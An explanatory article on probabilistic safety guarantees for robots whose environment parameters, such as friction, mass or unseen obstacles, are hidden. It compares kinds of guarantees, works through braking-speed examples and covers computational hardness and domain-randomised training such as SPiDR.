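# High-probability safety guarantees for robots in varying and unobserved environments

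## What does it mean to guarantee safety in an environment the robot cannot observe?

A safety guarantee for a robot is a bound on how often the robot will do something its designers forbid, such as hit a person or fall over. Such bounds are easiest to prove when the designers know the machine and its surroundings in detail, but often they don't. A delivery robot may meet dry concrete at one site and wet tiles at the next, carrying a payload nobody has weighed, with sensors that measure neither friction nor mass. In such cases engineers rarely try to prove that failure is impossible, and instead look for a high-probability guarantee that forbidden events will be rare over the environments and runs the robot will meet. Published guarantees differ in what they count (steps, runs or whole environments) and in which random draws the probability covers, so two robots with the same stated figure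 can differ greatly in how safe they are in practice.

### Policy, reward, cost and violation

A robot's policy, π, maps what the robot has observed to its next action. In reinforcement learning (RL), an algorithm finds a policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator, adjusting it to increase a numerical reward such as distance walked or parcels delivered. A run, or episode in RL papers, is a sequence of T steps from a starting state. A violation is an event in the run that the safety specification forbids.

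Safety enters the mathematics through a second number, the cost. In the simplest case a step costs 1 if the robot is in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, which Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define as an ordinary decision process (states, actions, the probability of each next state, a reward and a distribution of starting states) together with a safety constraint. If R(π) is the expected total reward of a run and C(π) its expected total cost, the most common version is:

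maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here d is a limit that a person chooses. Papers often discount both totals, so that later steps count for less.

One could instead drop the constraint and subtract a penalty for unsafe steps from the reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can check before training which penalty weight corresponds to a desired level of safety. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, and too severe a penalty may stop the robot from learning anything. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* when they trained a humanoid robot to squat. A penalty worked about as well as their constrained method when they chose the weight well, but the right weight depended heavily on the task.

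The expected-cost constraint is popular in large part because cost adds up over steps just as reward does, so an algorithm can combine the two into one weighted sum and reuse ordinary RL methods. The probability that a run *ever* becomes unsafe does not add up this way, and Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* that the usual algorithms cannot handle it without an additive substitute. As a result, more research addresses expected cost. Among the representative works that Wachi and colleagues list, more than twenty address expected cumulative cost and four address the probability of any violation in a run.

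### A configuration that the robot cannot read

A constrained Markov decision process has a single set of transition probabilities, so it describes a single site. To describe many sites, let φ be the environment configuration, meaning the physical conditions of one deployment. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, add φ to the model and call the result a constrained hidden-parameter Markov decision process. At the start of each run, φ is drawn at random from an environment distribution. The same action in the same state then leads to different next states under different φ. The robot never receives φ, so its policy can use only the current state and what it infers from the transitions it has observed. In their simulations, values for gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction are drawn anew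 each episode from the interval 0.3 to 1.7.

An older formulation treats φ as an unobserved part of the state, which gives a partially observable Markov decision process. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, consider this infeasible for real environments because it requires someone to specify the distribution of environments explicitly. They assume instead that such a distribution exists and that engineers have only a sample of environments from it. Most statistical guarantees rest on a similar assumption.

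Some configurations stay fixed for the whole run and others change during it. Payload mass is usually fixed, so the first few seconds of motion provide information about the rest of the run. Wind gusts can change during a run, as can obstacles. In the drone task of Mestres and colleagues, some obstacles move at random within a ten-second episode and others head for the drone. We can still use one φ per run if φ stands for the entire history of the wind or the obstacles, and Majumdar and colleagues do include wind gusts in what they call the environment. But what the robot learned about φ five seconds ago may no longer help it.

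Hidden dynamics also differ from unseen obstacles. Friction affects every step the robot takes, so the robot can estimate it by comparing its predicted motion with its actual motion. An obstacle that no sensor detects may have no effect until contact. *Safety Gym*, the benchmark suite by Ray and colleagues, falls between these cases. Its layout is new in every episode, but simulated lidar generally reports hazards and goals as the robot moves, as *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes for the successor suite, Safety Gymnasium. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) studies a harder case, a robot arm whose policy does not observe the obstacles. When the reward penalised only collisions, the arm learned to pass within 9.6 mm of the obstacles, because a near miss was penalised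 no more than a wide detour. Its rate of safe success fell sharply when the obstacles were thicker than those in training. Adding a penalty for proximity, which the trainer could compute even though the policy could not observe the obstacles, restored a margin.

### Four guarantees

Fix a policy and a configuration. The probability that a run violates safety there is

p(φ) = P(at least one violation in T steps, given φ)

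The randomness in p(φ) comes from whatever differs between two runs in the same configuration: the starting state, sensor noise, and the policy's random choices. Four kinds of guarantee are in use.

- Average guarantee: the mean of p(φ) over the environment distribution is at most ε. In symbols, E[p(φ)] ≤ ε. This is the chance that one run in one newly drawn environment goes wrong.
- Share guarantee: p(φ) exceeds a tolerance α in at most a share ε of environments, or P(p(φ) > α) ≤ ε.
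- Every-environment guarantee: p(φ) ≤ α for every φ in a stated set.
- Expected-cost or rate guarantee: if N is the number of violating steps in a run, then E[N] ≤ d, or E[N]/T stays below some limit.

Majumdar and colleagues give an average guarantee. For a simulated ground robot that avoids obstacles, they use 1,000 training environments to prove that the expected rate of collision-free runs in new environments is at least 87.9%, so the mean of p is at most 12.1%. Their basic set-up treats every source of chance, including the starting position, as part of the environment. A fixed policy then either always succeeds or always fails in a given environment, so p(φ) is 0 or 1 and its mean is the share of environments in which the policy fails. The choice of which sources of chance belong to φ and which belong to the run is partly a convention, and it can make two of these guarantees coincide.

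The share form suits problems where the outcome is still random after φ is fixed. In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) separate uncertainty about which environment the system will meet from uncertainty about the transition probabilities inside that environment. They approximate the transition probabilities with models that give a range for each one. Their combined guarantee bounds the risk that performance in an unseen environment falls short of a chosen level.

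An every-environment guarantee is appealing because it needs no distribution over environments, but someone must specify the set of environments it covers. If that set includes sheet ice, the policy must be safe on sheet ice, however rarely the robot will encounter it. Ma and colleagues give a narrower guarantee, requiring that a whole trajectory stay safe with at least a chosen probability under one unknown set of dynamics, with no distribution over configurations. This bounds p for a single φ, and the bound does not carry over to another site.

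A rate guarantee can hold on average over φ or for each φ separately. In the model of Kwon and colleagues, the overall cost objective averages over hidden parameters, while the safety constraint limits the long-run rate of violating steps given φ.

These forms convert into one another only loosely. If p(φ) is at most α everywhere, its mean is also at most α. If p exceeds α in at most a share ε of environments, the mean is at most α + ε, because those environments add at most ε even if every run in them fails. In the other direction, Markov's inequality shows only that a mean of m limits the share of environments above α to at most m/α. Showing from the mean alone that at most 1% of environments exceed a tolerance of 0.5% would therefore require a mean of 0.005%, a hundredth of the tolerance.

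Suppose, for example, that a robot may work on any of 100 floors, all equally likely. Policy A fails on every run on one floor and never fails on the other 99. Policy B fails in 1% of runs on every floor. Both have a mean p of 1%. If a run stops at the first violation, both also have 0.01 expected violations per run.

| Requirement | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of p at most 1% | met | met |
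| Expected violations per run at most 0.01 | met | met |
| p above 0.5% on at most 1% of floors | met (1 floor above) | not met (100 floors above) |
| p at most 2% on every floor | not met | met |

At a tolerance of 0.5%, A is acceptable on 99 floors and B on none. At 2%, B is acceptable on all 100, while A still fails on its one bad floor. Neither policy is safer in general, and the choice between them depends on the deployment. If a customer keeps the robot on one randomly chosen floor for 100 independent runs, the chance of at least one violation is 1% with A and about 63% with B, but if the floor is A's bad one, all 100 runs fail. If the robot moves to a new randomly chosen floor before each run, the chance is about 63% for both, and failure counts can't distinguish the policies. Tests easily reveal A's fault, but only if they include the bad floor.

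### Confidence is a separate probability

Nobody can compute the mean of p, or the share of bad environments, exactly. Engineers estimate such quantities from test runs, training environments or other measurements, and a sample can mislead. One that happens to miss every slippery floor will yield a bound that is too good. The confidence, 1−δ, is the probability over draws of the data that the resulting bound is true. An average guarantee in full therefore has one probability inside another:

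P over data (E[p(φ)] ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

The risk level ε bounds the probability of a violation on a future run, and δ bounds the probability that the procedure produces a false bound. Lowering δ from 5% to 0.1% makes the bound less likely to be false but does not make the robot safer. It also requires more data or a larger ε, and statistical test bounds determine how much. If a certificate's ε is chosen in advance, ε + δ is a crude upper bound on the probability of a violation on the next run, taken over both the data and that run.

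*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) also separates the violation level from the confidence in it. Computing a policy's exact violation level would require enumerating all possible trajectories, so the method samples trajectories, bounds the violation level, and attaches a separate confidence to the bounds. A guarantee can also be weak even when it holds with high confidence. The main safety theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) holds with probability at least 1−2δ over the randomness of learning and model sampling, but it bounds only the *expected* cost. The paper notes that individual trajectories may exceed the bound, and that its experiments can only estimate the expectation from a finite number of evaluation runs.

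The same letter can mean different things in different papers. Mestres and colleagues use δ for the tolerated probability that a run leaves the safe set, which is a risk level. Kwon and colleagues use it for both the limit on the cost rate and the rate at which a prediction region misses the true next state, written η from here on. The regions come from conformal prediction, which uses past prediction errors to construct an interval or region with a chosen probability of containing the next outcome. In standard conformal prediction, that probability is taken jointly over the past data and the new outcome, so it does not split into a risk and a confidence.

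### From steps to whole runs

Kwon and colleagues set η to 2% per step, and their theorem ties the long-run rate of violations to that figure if the prediction regions keep their coverage and a safe action is always available. At a 2% rate, a robot would violate safety on about 20 steps in a run of 1,000.

It implies 20 expected violations, and surprisingly little else. One robot might violate safety on exactly 20 steps of every run, so that no run is safe. Another might spend one run in 50 entirely in an unsafe state and complete the other 49 without incident, so that 98% of runs are safe. A third might face an independent 2% chance at each step, and its chance of a clean run would be 0.98 to the power 1,000, about two in a billion. All three have the same rate. In general,

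E[N]/T ≤ P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N]

The left side holds because a bad run contains at most T violating steps, and the right side holds because it contains at least one. Wachi and colleagues prove the right-hand inequality by summing the probabilities of violation at each step. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) likewise notes that a high average probability of safety per step is necessary but not sufficient for safe runs. The total also does not show how costs accrue. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, criticise it for treating rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones, and propose also tracking the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps.

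The union bound can turn per-step probabilities into a guarantee for whole runs without knowing how violations cluster. The probability of at least one violation in a run is at most the sum of the probabilities at each step. To guarantee in this way that 99% of 1,000-step runs are safe, that sum can be at most 1%, which leaves 0.001% per step. If violations are independent, this is only slightly stricter than necessary, since 0.001005% per step would be enough. If violations come in long stretches, it can be far too strict. For example, if a robot only ever falls at the first step and then stays down for the whole run, a per-step rate of 1% is enough. Ma and colleagues call the union bound potentially over-conservative when prediction errors accumulate over a horizon, and they score whole trajectories instead.

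Mestres and colleagues turn the same division into a constraint for training. If ε is the tolerated risk for a run of T steps, each unsafe step adds 1 − ε/T to a total and each safe step subtracts ε/T. Whenever the expected total is at most zero, the probability of any violation in the run is at most ε. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so it rules out some policies that would have met the run-level requirement. They also discount later steps because training went better that way, but this raises the guaranteed risk from ε to κε, where κ grows with the discounting and the length of the run. For 500 steps, or ten seconds of their humanoid's control at 50 steps a second, a discount factor of 0.99 would make κ about 30, so a nominal risk of 1% would become a proved bound of about 30%. That factor is common in reinforcement learning but may not be the one they used. Training with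 a smaller ε can restore the original guarantee, but it makes the policy more cautious. The violation rates they plot are measured fractions of episodes with at least one violation, not proved bounds. The paper acknowledges that its experiments do not meet all the assumptions of its theorems and that the proved bounds are loose compared with the safety achieved.

A run-level figure also can't be interpreted without its horizon. At 50 steps a second, a 1,000-step run lasts 20 seconds. An eight-hour shift contains 1,440 such runs, so if 1% of them fail, the operator should expect about 14 failures per shift.

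### The customary limit of 25

If N is the number of violations in a run, then P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N], so a limit on expected violations also bounds the probability that a run contains any violation. A limit of 0.01 ensures that at least 99% of runs are free of violations. A limit of 1 or more gives no useful bound, because every probability is at most 1.

The usual limit in the Safety Gym family of benchmarks is far above that. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) cites 25 as the typical threshold in Safety Gymnasium, and *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* applies it to navigation episodes of 1,000 steps. With a cost of 1 for each unsafe step, a policy may therefore be in violation 2.5% of the time. A policy at the limit could violate safety in as few as 2.5% of its runs or in all of them, and it would pass either way. *Utility-Constrained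 Policy Optimization* (2026) follows the usual procedure of first checking whether the mean cost is below 25 and then comparing rewards. Its training constraint is stricter in form, since it penalises any excess over a cost budget in individual runs, but compliance is still judged by the mean cost.

Wagner and colleagues argue that a positive cost limit is reasonable for battery use or wear but misguided for collisions, where no amount is acceptable, so they set the limit at zero. Because costs cannot be negative, an expected cost of zero means that the probability of any violation is zero, both at each step and over a whole run. This limit is hard to meet in practice. Kwon and colleagues trained every method in their comparison with a cost limit of zero, and several of the established algorithms still violated safety regularly, even though they received the true hidden parameters as input.

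## Why does safety across unknown environments cost task reward?

A policy that cannot observe φ has to act the same way in environments that require different actions, at least until it has gathered some evidence about which one it is in. If it must be safe in all of them, the most dangerous one limits what it may do in the others. We can calculate the lost reward in a simple case, where a robot has to brake on an unfamiliar floor.

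### One speed limit for every floor

Suppose a robot must always be able to stop within 2 m. Friction can slow it by at most μg, where μ is the friction coefficient of the floor and g is 9.81 m/s². Braking from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2μg), if we ignore reaction time, so the speed limit is

v = √(2μg × 2 m)

This gives about 5.6 m/s on a floor with μ = 0.8 and 2.8 m/s on one with μ = 0.2. Suppose μ is uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 0.8 across the floors where the robot may work. On any given floor, the robot can either always or never stop in time from a given speed, so the average and share guarantees are equivalent here.

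| Robot and requirement | Speed | Floors where it overruns 2 m | Mean time for 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot read μ, must stop on every floor | 2.8 m/s | none | 36 s |
| Cannot read μ, may fail on 5% of floors | 3.0 m/s | 5% | 33 s |
| Reads μ, must stop on every floor | 2.8 to 5.6 m/s, mean 4.4 m/s | none | 24 s |

The second row follows because 5% of floors have μ below 0.23. Accepting failures on those floors gains only 0.2 m/s, while reading μ gains about 1.6 m/s on average with no failures. A robot that cannot read μ would have to overrun on about 47% of floors to match that mean speed. So most of the lost speed here comes from not knowing μ, and a robot that estimates friction during the run can recover part of it. All of the loss is on the less slippery floors, because 2.8 m/s is already the right speed on the most slippery one.

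Tolerating risk gains little when μ is uniformly distributed, but it can gain more under other distributions. If 99% of floors had μ = 0.8 and 1% had μ = 0.2, a robot allowed to fail on 1% of floors could drive at 5.6 m/s, twice the worst-case limit. Requiring worst-case safety reduces performance most when the worst environment is both rare and much worse than the rest. Schnitzer and colleagues describe a similar choice for a drone that flies to a target past obstacles in unknown wind. The short route is safe in light wind, but a policy that must be safe in every wind takes a longer route through a less cluttered area, even on calm days. Their method lets the user discard the k worst sampled environments, which raises the guaranteed performance but also raises the bound on the risk that performance in a new environment falls below the guarantee.

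A failure probability doesn't measure how severe the failures are. At 3.0 m/s on the most slippery floor, the robot needs 2.3 m to stop, so it would hit an obstacle 2 m away at about 1.1 m/s. At 5.6 m/s it needs 8 m and would hit the same obstacle at about 4.9 m/s. Each collision counts as one violation, though the second has about twenty times the energy.

### What averages and penalty weights permit

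Relaxing the worst-case rule to require a stopping distance of at most 2 m *on average* over floors would not protect people on slippery floors, because short stops on grippy floors would offset the long ones in the average. With μ uniform between 0.2 and 0.8, the average rule permits about 4.1 m/s. At that speed, the robot exceeds 2 m on 39% of floors and takes 4.3 m to stop on the worst one.

A weighted sum of reward and safety penalty brings back the problem of choosing the penalty weight. Suppose the robot's top speed is 5.6 m/s, F(v) is the share of floors where it overruns at speed v, and the designer picks the speed that maximises v − λF(v). With λ at about 3.9, the best speed is 3.0 m/s and the robot overruns on 5% of floors, as intended. If someone then doubles the reward for each metre per second without changing λ, the best speed becomes 5.6 m/s and the robot overruns on practically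 every floor. The 5% depended on the particular combination of weight, reward scale and floor distribution, because the objective itself didn't include a 5% limit.

Some risk levels also can't be achieved with any weight. Suppose 5% of floors have μ = 0.2, another 5% have μ = 0.25, and the rest have μ = 0.8. The fastest fixed speed that overruns on at most 5% of floors is 3.1 m/s. But the weighted sum is highest at 5.6 m/s if λ is below 28, and at 2.8 m/s if λ is above 28. The robot overruns on 10% of floors at 5.6 m/s and on none at 2.8 m/s. If it tossed a coin before each run to choose between these two speeds, its average failure probability would be 5% and its mean speed would be 4.2 m/s, which is faster than 3.1 m/s. This would meet a 5% limit on average failure probability, but it would break a 5% limit on the share of floors where the robot can overrun, because it would overrun in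 half of its runs on 10% of floors.

*Risk-Aware Off-Road Navigation via a Learned Speed Distribution Map* (2022) measured the effect of such a weight, the planner's risk weight β, on a wheeled off-road robot, a Clearpath Warthog. The experiment ran each start-goal pair three times at each of five β values in an environment absent from training. Raising β from 0 to 0.6 lowered the average speed and raised the success rate from 42% to 72%. The same β could give a different success rate in another environment. Success meant reaching the goal, so the 28% of runs that failed did not necessarily end in collisions.

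A penalty can make the robot slow down only where it has reason to. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) trained a model to predict the probability of collision and estimate its own uncertainty, and made the collision cost depend on both. The robot then drives slowly in unfamiliar settings and faster where the model is confident, which avoids some of the loss from a single speed limit. But the uncertainty estimate comes from an ensemble of neural networks and doesn't provide a proven bound on collisions.

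### Obstacles in space the robot has not seen

The 2 m in the braking example could also be the range of the robot's sensor. Even on a floor with a known μ of 0.8, the robot then could not safely exceed 5.6 m/s, because an obstacle might be just out of range. *Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments* (Janson, Hu and Pavone, 2018) generalises this limit to robots that move through unmapped space.

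They call a policy safe if its next action is guaranteed to avoid collision in every environment that agrees with what the robot has perceived so far. Their argument uses an older concept from motion planning, the inevitable collision state, from which the robot will hit something whatever it does next. If the robot is moving too fast to stop or turn within the space it has observed to be free, it is certain to collide in an environment where obstacles fill all the unobserved space. That environment is consistent with its observations, so a safe policy must never enter a state from which collision would be inevitable there. This rule applies however unlikely the environment is, even when prior evidence suggests the space is empty, because the robot cannot verify that in time.

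This gives two benchmarks for the quantity a planner minimizes on the way to a goal, such as travel time. The first is its value on the best collision-free path for a planner with the full map. The second adds the restriction on inevitable collision states, so it is at least as high. Janson and colleagues prove that no safe policy can do better than the second benchmark, and that a safe policy attains it if its guess about the unseen map is correct. The gap between the benchmarks is therefore the amount that guaranteed safety adds in unmapped space, even when the planner guesses perfectly. For a robot whose stopping distance from top speed exceeds its sensing radius, the gap is positive even in an empty environment, because the fastest path is to accelerate to top speed and stay there, which no safe policy can do.

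The guarantee assumes that obstacles don't move, that the robot's motion and sensing are free of noise, and that the robot always knows its own state and dynamics. If people can walk into the robot's path, stopping no longer guarantees safety, because they may collide with a parked robot. Unknown friction violates the assumption that the robot knows its dynamics. If friction and obstacles were both unknown, the set of forbidden states would have to account for the most slippery floor as well as the worst map, and a robot with a 2 m sensor would again be limited to 2.8 m/s.

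Janson and colleagues tested a practical version of their safe planner in simulation on 500 random hallway maps. The simulated vehicle had a top speed of 9 m/s and could brake at 1 m/s², so it needed about 40 m to stop from top speed. They compared it with an earlier planner by Richter, Vega-Brown and Roy, which was trained on 50,000 hallway maps and penalizes collisions by an adjustable weight. The earlier planner matched the safe planner's travel time only at a weight where it collided in roughly 5% of runs. When the weight was high enough to bring collisions near zero, the earlier planner's travel time rose far above the safe planner's.

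The two planners differ in more than their treatment of risk, so that result does not necessarily contradict the idea that safety reduces reward. The safe planner accounts for what the robot will see later. It has the robot swing wide before a corner, which lengthens the path but reveals the next hallway sooner, so the robot needs to brake less. Janson and colleagues attribute the safe planner's advantage to this foresight. A planner that had the same foresight but was allowed to take small risks could do at least as well, since it could always choose the safe path. The comparison also averages the earlier planner's travel times only over runs without a collision.

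If a small probability of collision is allowed, the robot no longer has to be safe in the worst possible map. It may enter a state in which it could not avoid an unseen obstacle, provided that such an obstacle is improbable enough. The planner then needs an estimate of that probability. In the method of Janson and colleagues, a wrong guess about the unseen map only makes the robot lose time, even if the guess comes from an unreliable learned model. But a planner that relies on probabilities can exceed its collision limit if its model is wrong. Small risks at each blind corner also add up over a run.

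### Computing the best policy

The reward losses so far assume the best policy that meets each requirement. For braking, that policy can be found with one line of algebra, because a speed that is safe on the most slippery floor is safe on all of them. Finding the best policy becomes hard when an action that reduces risk in one environment increases it in another. For example, keeping left is safer for a drone in a crosswind if the wind pushes it to the right, but more dangerous if the wind pushes it to the left.

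The standard model for this is the multiple-environment Markov decision process, a finite set of decision processes with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. The designer knows every process in the set but not which one the robot will face, and assumes no distribution over them. Schnitzer and colleagues state that finding an optimal memoryless robust policy, one that chooses each action from the current state alone, is NP-hard even for two fully known environments. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem could be used to solve every problem in the class NP in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

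*Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2014) proves this result for policies with unlimited memory as well as memoryless ones, so adding memory doesn't avoid the difficulty. The proof starts from a known NP-hard problem, dividing a list of positive integers into two groups with equal products. For each integer n, the robot takes one step and chooses between actions a and b. In the first environment, a leads to the next step with probability 1/n and otherwise to a safe stop, while b always leads to the next step. In the second environment, the two actions swap roles. A hazard lies after the last step.

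The risk of reaching the hazard in the first environment is then 1 divided by the product of the integers where the robot chose a. In the second it is 1 divided by the product of those where it chose b. The product of the two risks is always the same, so lowering one raises the other. With the integers 2, 3, 4 and 6, the robot can choose a for 2 and 6 and b for 3 and 4, which makes both risks 1/12, the lowest limit that both can meet. With 2, 3, 4 and 5, the products cannot be equal. The best fixed choice gives risks of 10% and 8.33%, and a coin toss between that choice and the same choice with a and b swapped gives 9.17% in both. An equal split, if one existed, would give 9.13%. To decide whether a policy can keep both risks at or below 9.13%, an algorithm must in effect solve the puzzle. Memory can't help because every run still heading for the hazard has passed through the same states,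 so the robot can remember only its own past choices.

The numbers in this example are close together, but the problem can remain NP-hard even when an approximate answer is allowed. Raskin and Sankur prove this for a version in which the algorithm need only distinguish cases where the required probabilities are achievable from cases where every policy misses one of them by more than a given margin. The margin in their proof depends on the input and shrinks as the product of the integers grows. With twenty steps and integers around 10, it is below one in ten billion. The proof therefore leaves open whether an efficient algorithm could work to within, say, one percentage point, which would be enough for most robots. NP-hardness also describes only the worst inputs, so many practical problems may be easy, as braking is.

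Raskin and Sankur also find two easier cases. First, a policy with finite memory can approximate any achievable probabilities arbitrarily closely, though their bound on the memory needed is doubly exponential. Second, for two environments, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether some policy is safe with probability 1. The same is true for safety with probability arbitrarily close to 1, because the two requirements are equivalent. Requiring safety with probability 1 is therefore computationally easier than requiring 95%, but it gives up any extra reward a policy could earn by accepting a 5% chance of being unsafe.

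Even tasks that must succeed with certainty become difficult as the number of environments grows. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) gives an algorithm that decides whether one policy can reach a target with probability 1 in every environment. The algorithm uses polynomial memory, but such a policy may need memory exponential in the number of environments. According to the survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), this decision problem is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable in polynomial memory, which contains NP and is widely believed to be larger.

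The latest results concern expected reward in the worst environment over a fixed number of steps. Deciding whether a policy can reach a given level of this reward is PSPACE-complete if the policy may use its whole history. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, prove that if the policy may use only the current state and the time, the problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The restricted problem is therefore in PSPACE but still NP-hard. The restriction can also lower the reward, since optimal policies in these models generally need both memory and random choices.

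Because of these difficulties, many methods solve an easier problem. A common simplification gives each transition probability its own range and assumes that the worst value in each range can occur independently of the others. Schnitzer and colleagues note that robust versions of dynamic programming can then compute policies efficiently. Raskin and Sankur object that independence makes the guarantees overly pessimistic, because the real environment is fixed but unknown, and the robot's history provides information about it. In the crosswind example, the simplified model lets the wind reverse at every step, so the drone must leave room on both sides for the whole flight, even if a second of drift would reveal the direction of a steady wind.

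## Does training in many simulated environments make a policy safe?

The best policy for a set of hidden environments is hard to compute exactly, so engineers usually look for a good one by trial and error in simulation. In domain randomisation, they train one policy in many simulators whose physical parameters vary at random. Simulated falls are harmless, and thousands of simulators can run in parallel on one graphics card. But with this training alone, engineers can only check that the policy stays within the safety limit in simulation, and the real robot may behave differently from all the simulators.

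### Training with an average cost limit

As *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) defines it, domain randomisation maximises expected reward over a distribution of parameters such as mass, friction and time delay. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, extend this to a constrained problem:

maximise E[R_φ(π)] subject to E[C_φ(π)] ≤ d

Here R_φ(π) and C_φ(π) are the expected total reward and cost of policy π in configuration φ, and E is the mean over configurations. Training repeats four steps:

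1. Draw a batch of configurations from a distribution that the engineers have chosen.
2. Run the current policy in each configuration and record rewards and costs.
3. Average over the batch to estimate the mean reward and mean cost.
4. Update the policy.

There are several ways to do the last step. The CRPO algorithm changes the policy to reduce cost whenever the estimated mean cost is above d, and to increase reward otherwise. Primal-dual methods subtract a weighted cost from the reward. They raise the weight while the cost is above d and lower it while the cost is below, so the designer doesn't have to guess the weight.

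A policy that meets this limit in simulation can still exceed it on the real robot. One reason is that the limit applies to an average, so low costs in some configurations can offset high ones in others, as in the braking example.

### Mean, tail and worst-case limits

A stricter limit can give more weight to the bad configurations. For example, a robot might work on any of ten equally likely floors, of which eight are dry, one is wet and one is icy. The limit is an expected 10 unsafe steps per run.

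| Policy | Cost on each dry floor / wet / icy | Mean | Mean of worst 20% | Maximum | Reward | Limits met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 / 20 / 60 | 9.6 | 40 | 60 | 100 | mean |
| Medium | 2 / 4 / 14 | 3.4 | 9 | 14 | 80 | mean, worst 20% |
| Slow | 2 / 4 / 8 | 2.8 | 6 | 8 | 60 | all |
| Steady | 9 / 9 / 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 50 | all |

Training that maximises reward would select Fast under the limit on the mean, Medium under the limit on the worst 20%, and Slow under the limit on the maximum. Steady meets the limit on the maximum and Medium does not, even though Steady's mean cost is nearly three times Medium's.

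The mean cost over the worst share of floors is called the conditional value at risk. *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (2014) contrasts it with the value at risk, which is a quantile of the cost and does not measure losses beyond that quantile. For example, Fast has a cost of at most 20 on 90% of floors, and this would still be true if its cost on the icy floor were 600 instead of 60. A limit on the conditional value at risk also limits the share of floors with a high cost. If the mean cost over the worst 20% of floors is at most 10, then at most 20% of floors can have a cost above 10.

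*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2022) prefers this measure to the worst case, which it says may make a policy overly conservative. However, the paper takes the worst share of starting states, not of environments. A robot could meet such a limit and still fail on every icy floor, so we can't interpret the limit without knowing what the worst share is taken over.

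The stricter limits are also harder to estimate. If training draws ten floors at random, there is a 35% chance that none of them is icy. Medium's highest observed cost would then be at most 4, so Medium would appear to meet the maximum limit. More draws make this less likely, but when parameters vary continuously, no finite sample is certain to include the worst case.

None of these limits can correct an error that all the simulators share. In an example by As and colleagues, each of two actions can lead to a state with both reward and cost. The first action leads there with probability 60% in every simulator, and the second with probability 50%. In reality the probabilities are 70% and 60%. If the cost limit allows a probability of up to 60%, training chooses the first action, which breaks the limit in reality. The simulators are identical, so the mean, tail and maximum costs are the same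 and drawing more simulators makes no difference. The example can be adapted to any error, however small.

### Bounding real cost from simulated cost

SPiDR (Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization) addresses this problem by adding a term for simulator error to the cost. The term comes from comparing runs that start in simulator φ and switch to the real robot after t steps, for different values of t. A run that switches immediately has the real cost C*(π), and one that never switches has the simulated cost C_φ(π). Delaying the switch by one step replaces one real transition with a simulated one, which changes the total cost only because the robot may end up in a different next state.

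Two quantities limit this change. Let D_φ(s, a) be the distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state after action a in state s. As and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance between simulated and real next states over all ways of pairing them. Let L be the most that the expected remaining cost on the real robot can change per unit of distance between states. If γ is the discount factor, delaying the switch from step t to step t + 1 changes the expected cost by at most γ^(t+1) L D_φ(s_t, a_t), averaged over runs in the simulator. Adding up all the steps gives

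C*(π) ≤ E[C_φ(π)] + L · E[Σ γ^(t+1) D_φ(s_t, a_t)]

Small errors add up in this bound. With γ = 0.99, L = 1 per metre and an error of 1 cm at every step, the second term is about 1. If training keeps the whole right-hand side below d, the expected cost on the real robot is below d too.

Nobody knows L or D_φ before the robot runs, so SPiDR replaces the second term with a quantity it can compute in simulation. At each training step it gives the same state and action to n randomised simulators, and each predicts a next state. The disagreement v(s, a) is the variance of these predictions, summed over the components of the state. The training cost of the step becomes

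c(s, a) + λ v(s, a)

where c is the original cost and λ is a weight. Everything else in constrained domain randomisation stays the same, including the choice of algorithm.

Suppose μ varies from 0.2 to 0.8 across simulators for the braking robot from the previous section. If the robot coasts, all simulators predict the same speed a tenth of a second later, so there is no penalty. If it brakes as hard as each floor allows, the predicted speeds differ by up to 0.6 m/s, and it is penalized. If it brakes at no more than 0.2g, which every floor allows, the predictions agree again. A policy can therefore avoid the penalty by always braking gently, but to stop within 2 m it must then stay below 2.8 m/s, the worst-case speed limit.

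Disagreement between the simulators measures how sensitive a step is to the parameters that the engineers chose to vary, not how dangerous the step is. On a real floor with a friction coefficient of μ = 0.1, the robot would need 4 m to stop from 2.8 m/s, even though all the simulators predict that 2 m is enough.

### The assumption behind the guarantee

The proof rules out such cases by assuming that the simulators are close to reality. For every state and action, the real distribution of next states must lie within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of the average distribution over simulators. This divergence is infinite if the real robot can reach a next state to which the simulators give zero probability. Under this assumption, As and colleagues prove that, with a chosen confidence over the sampled predictions, the distance D_φ is at most the sum of a multiple of v, a multiple of the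 assumed divergence, and terms that shrink as n grows. They also assume a minimum spread in the predictions, so v is never zero and a large enough λ can cover all the terms.

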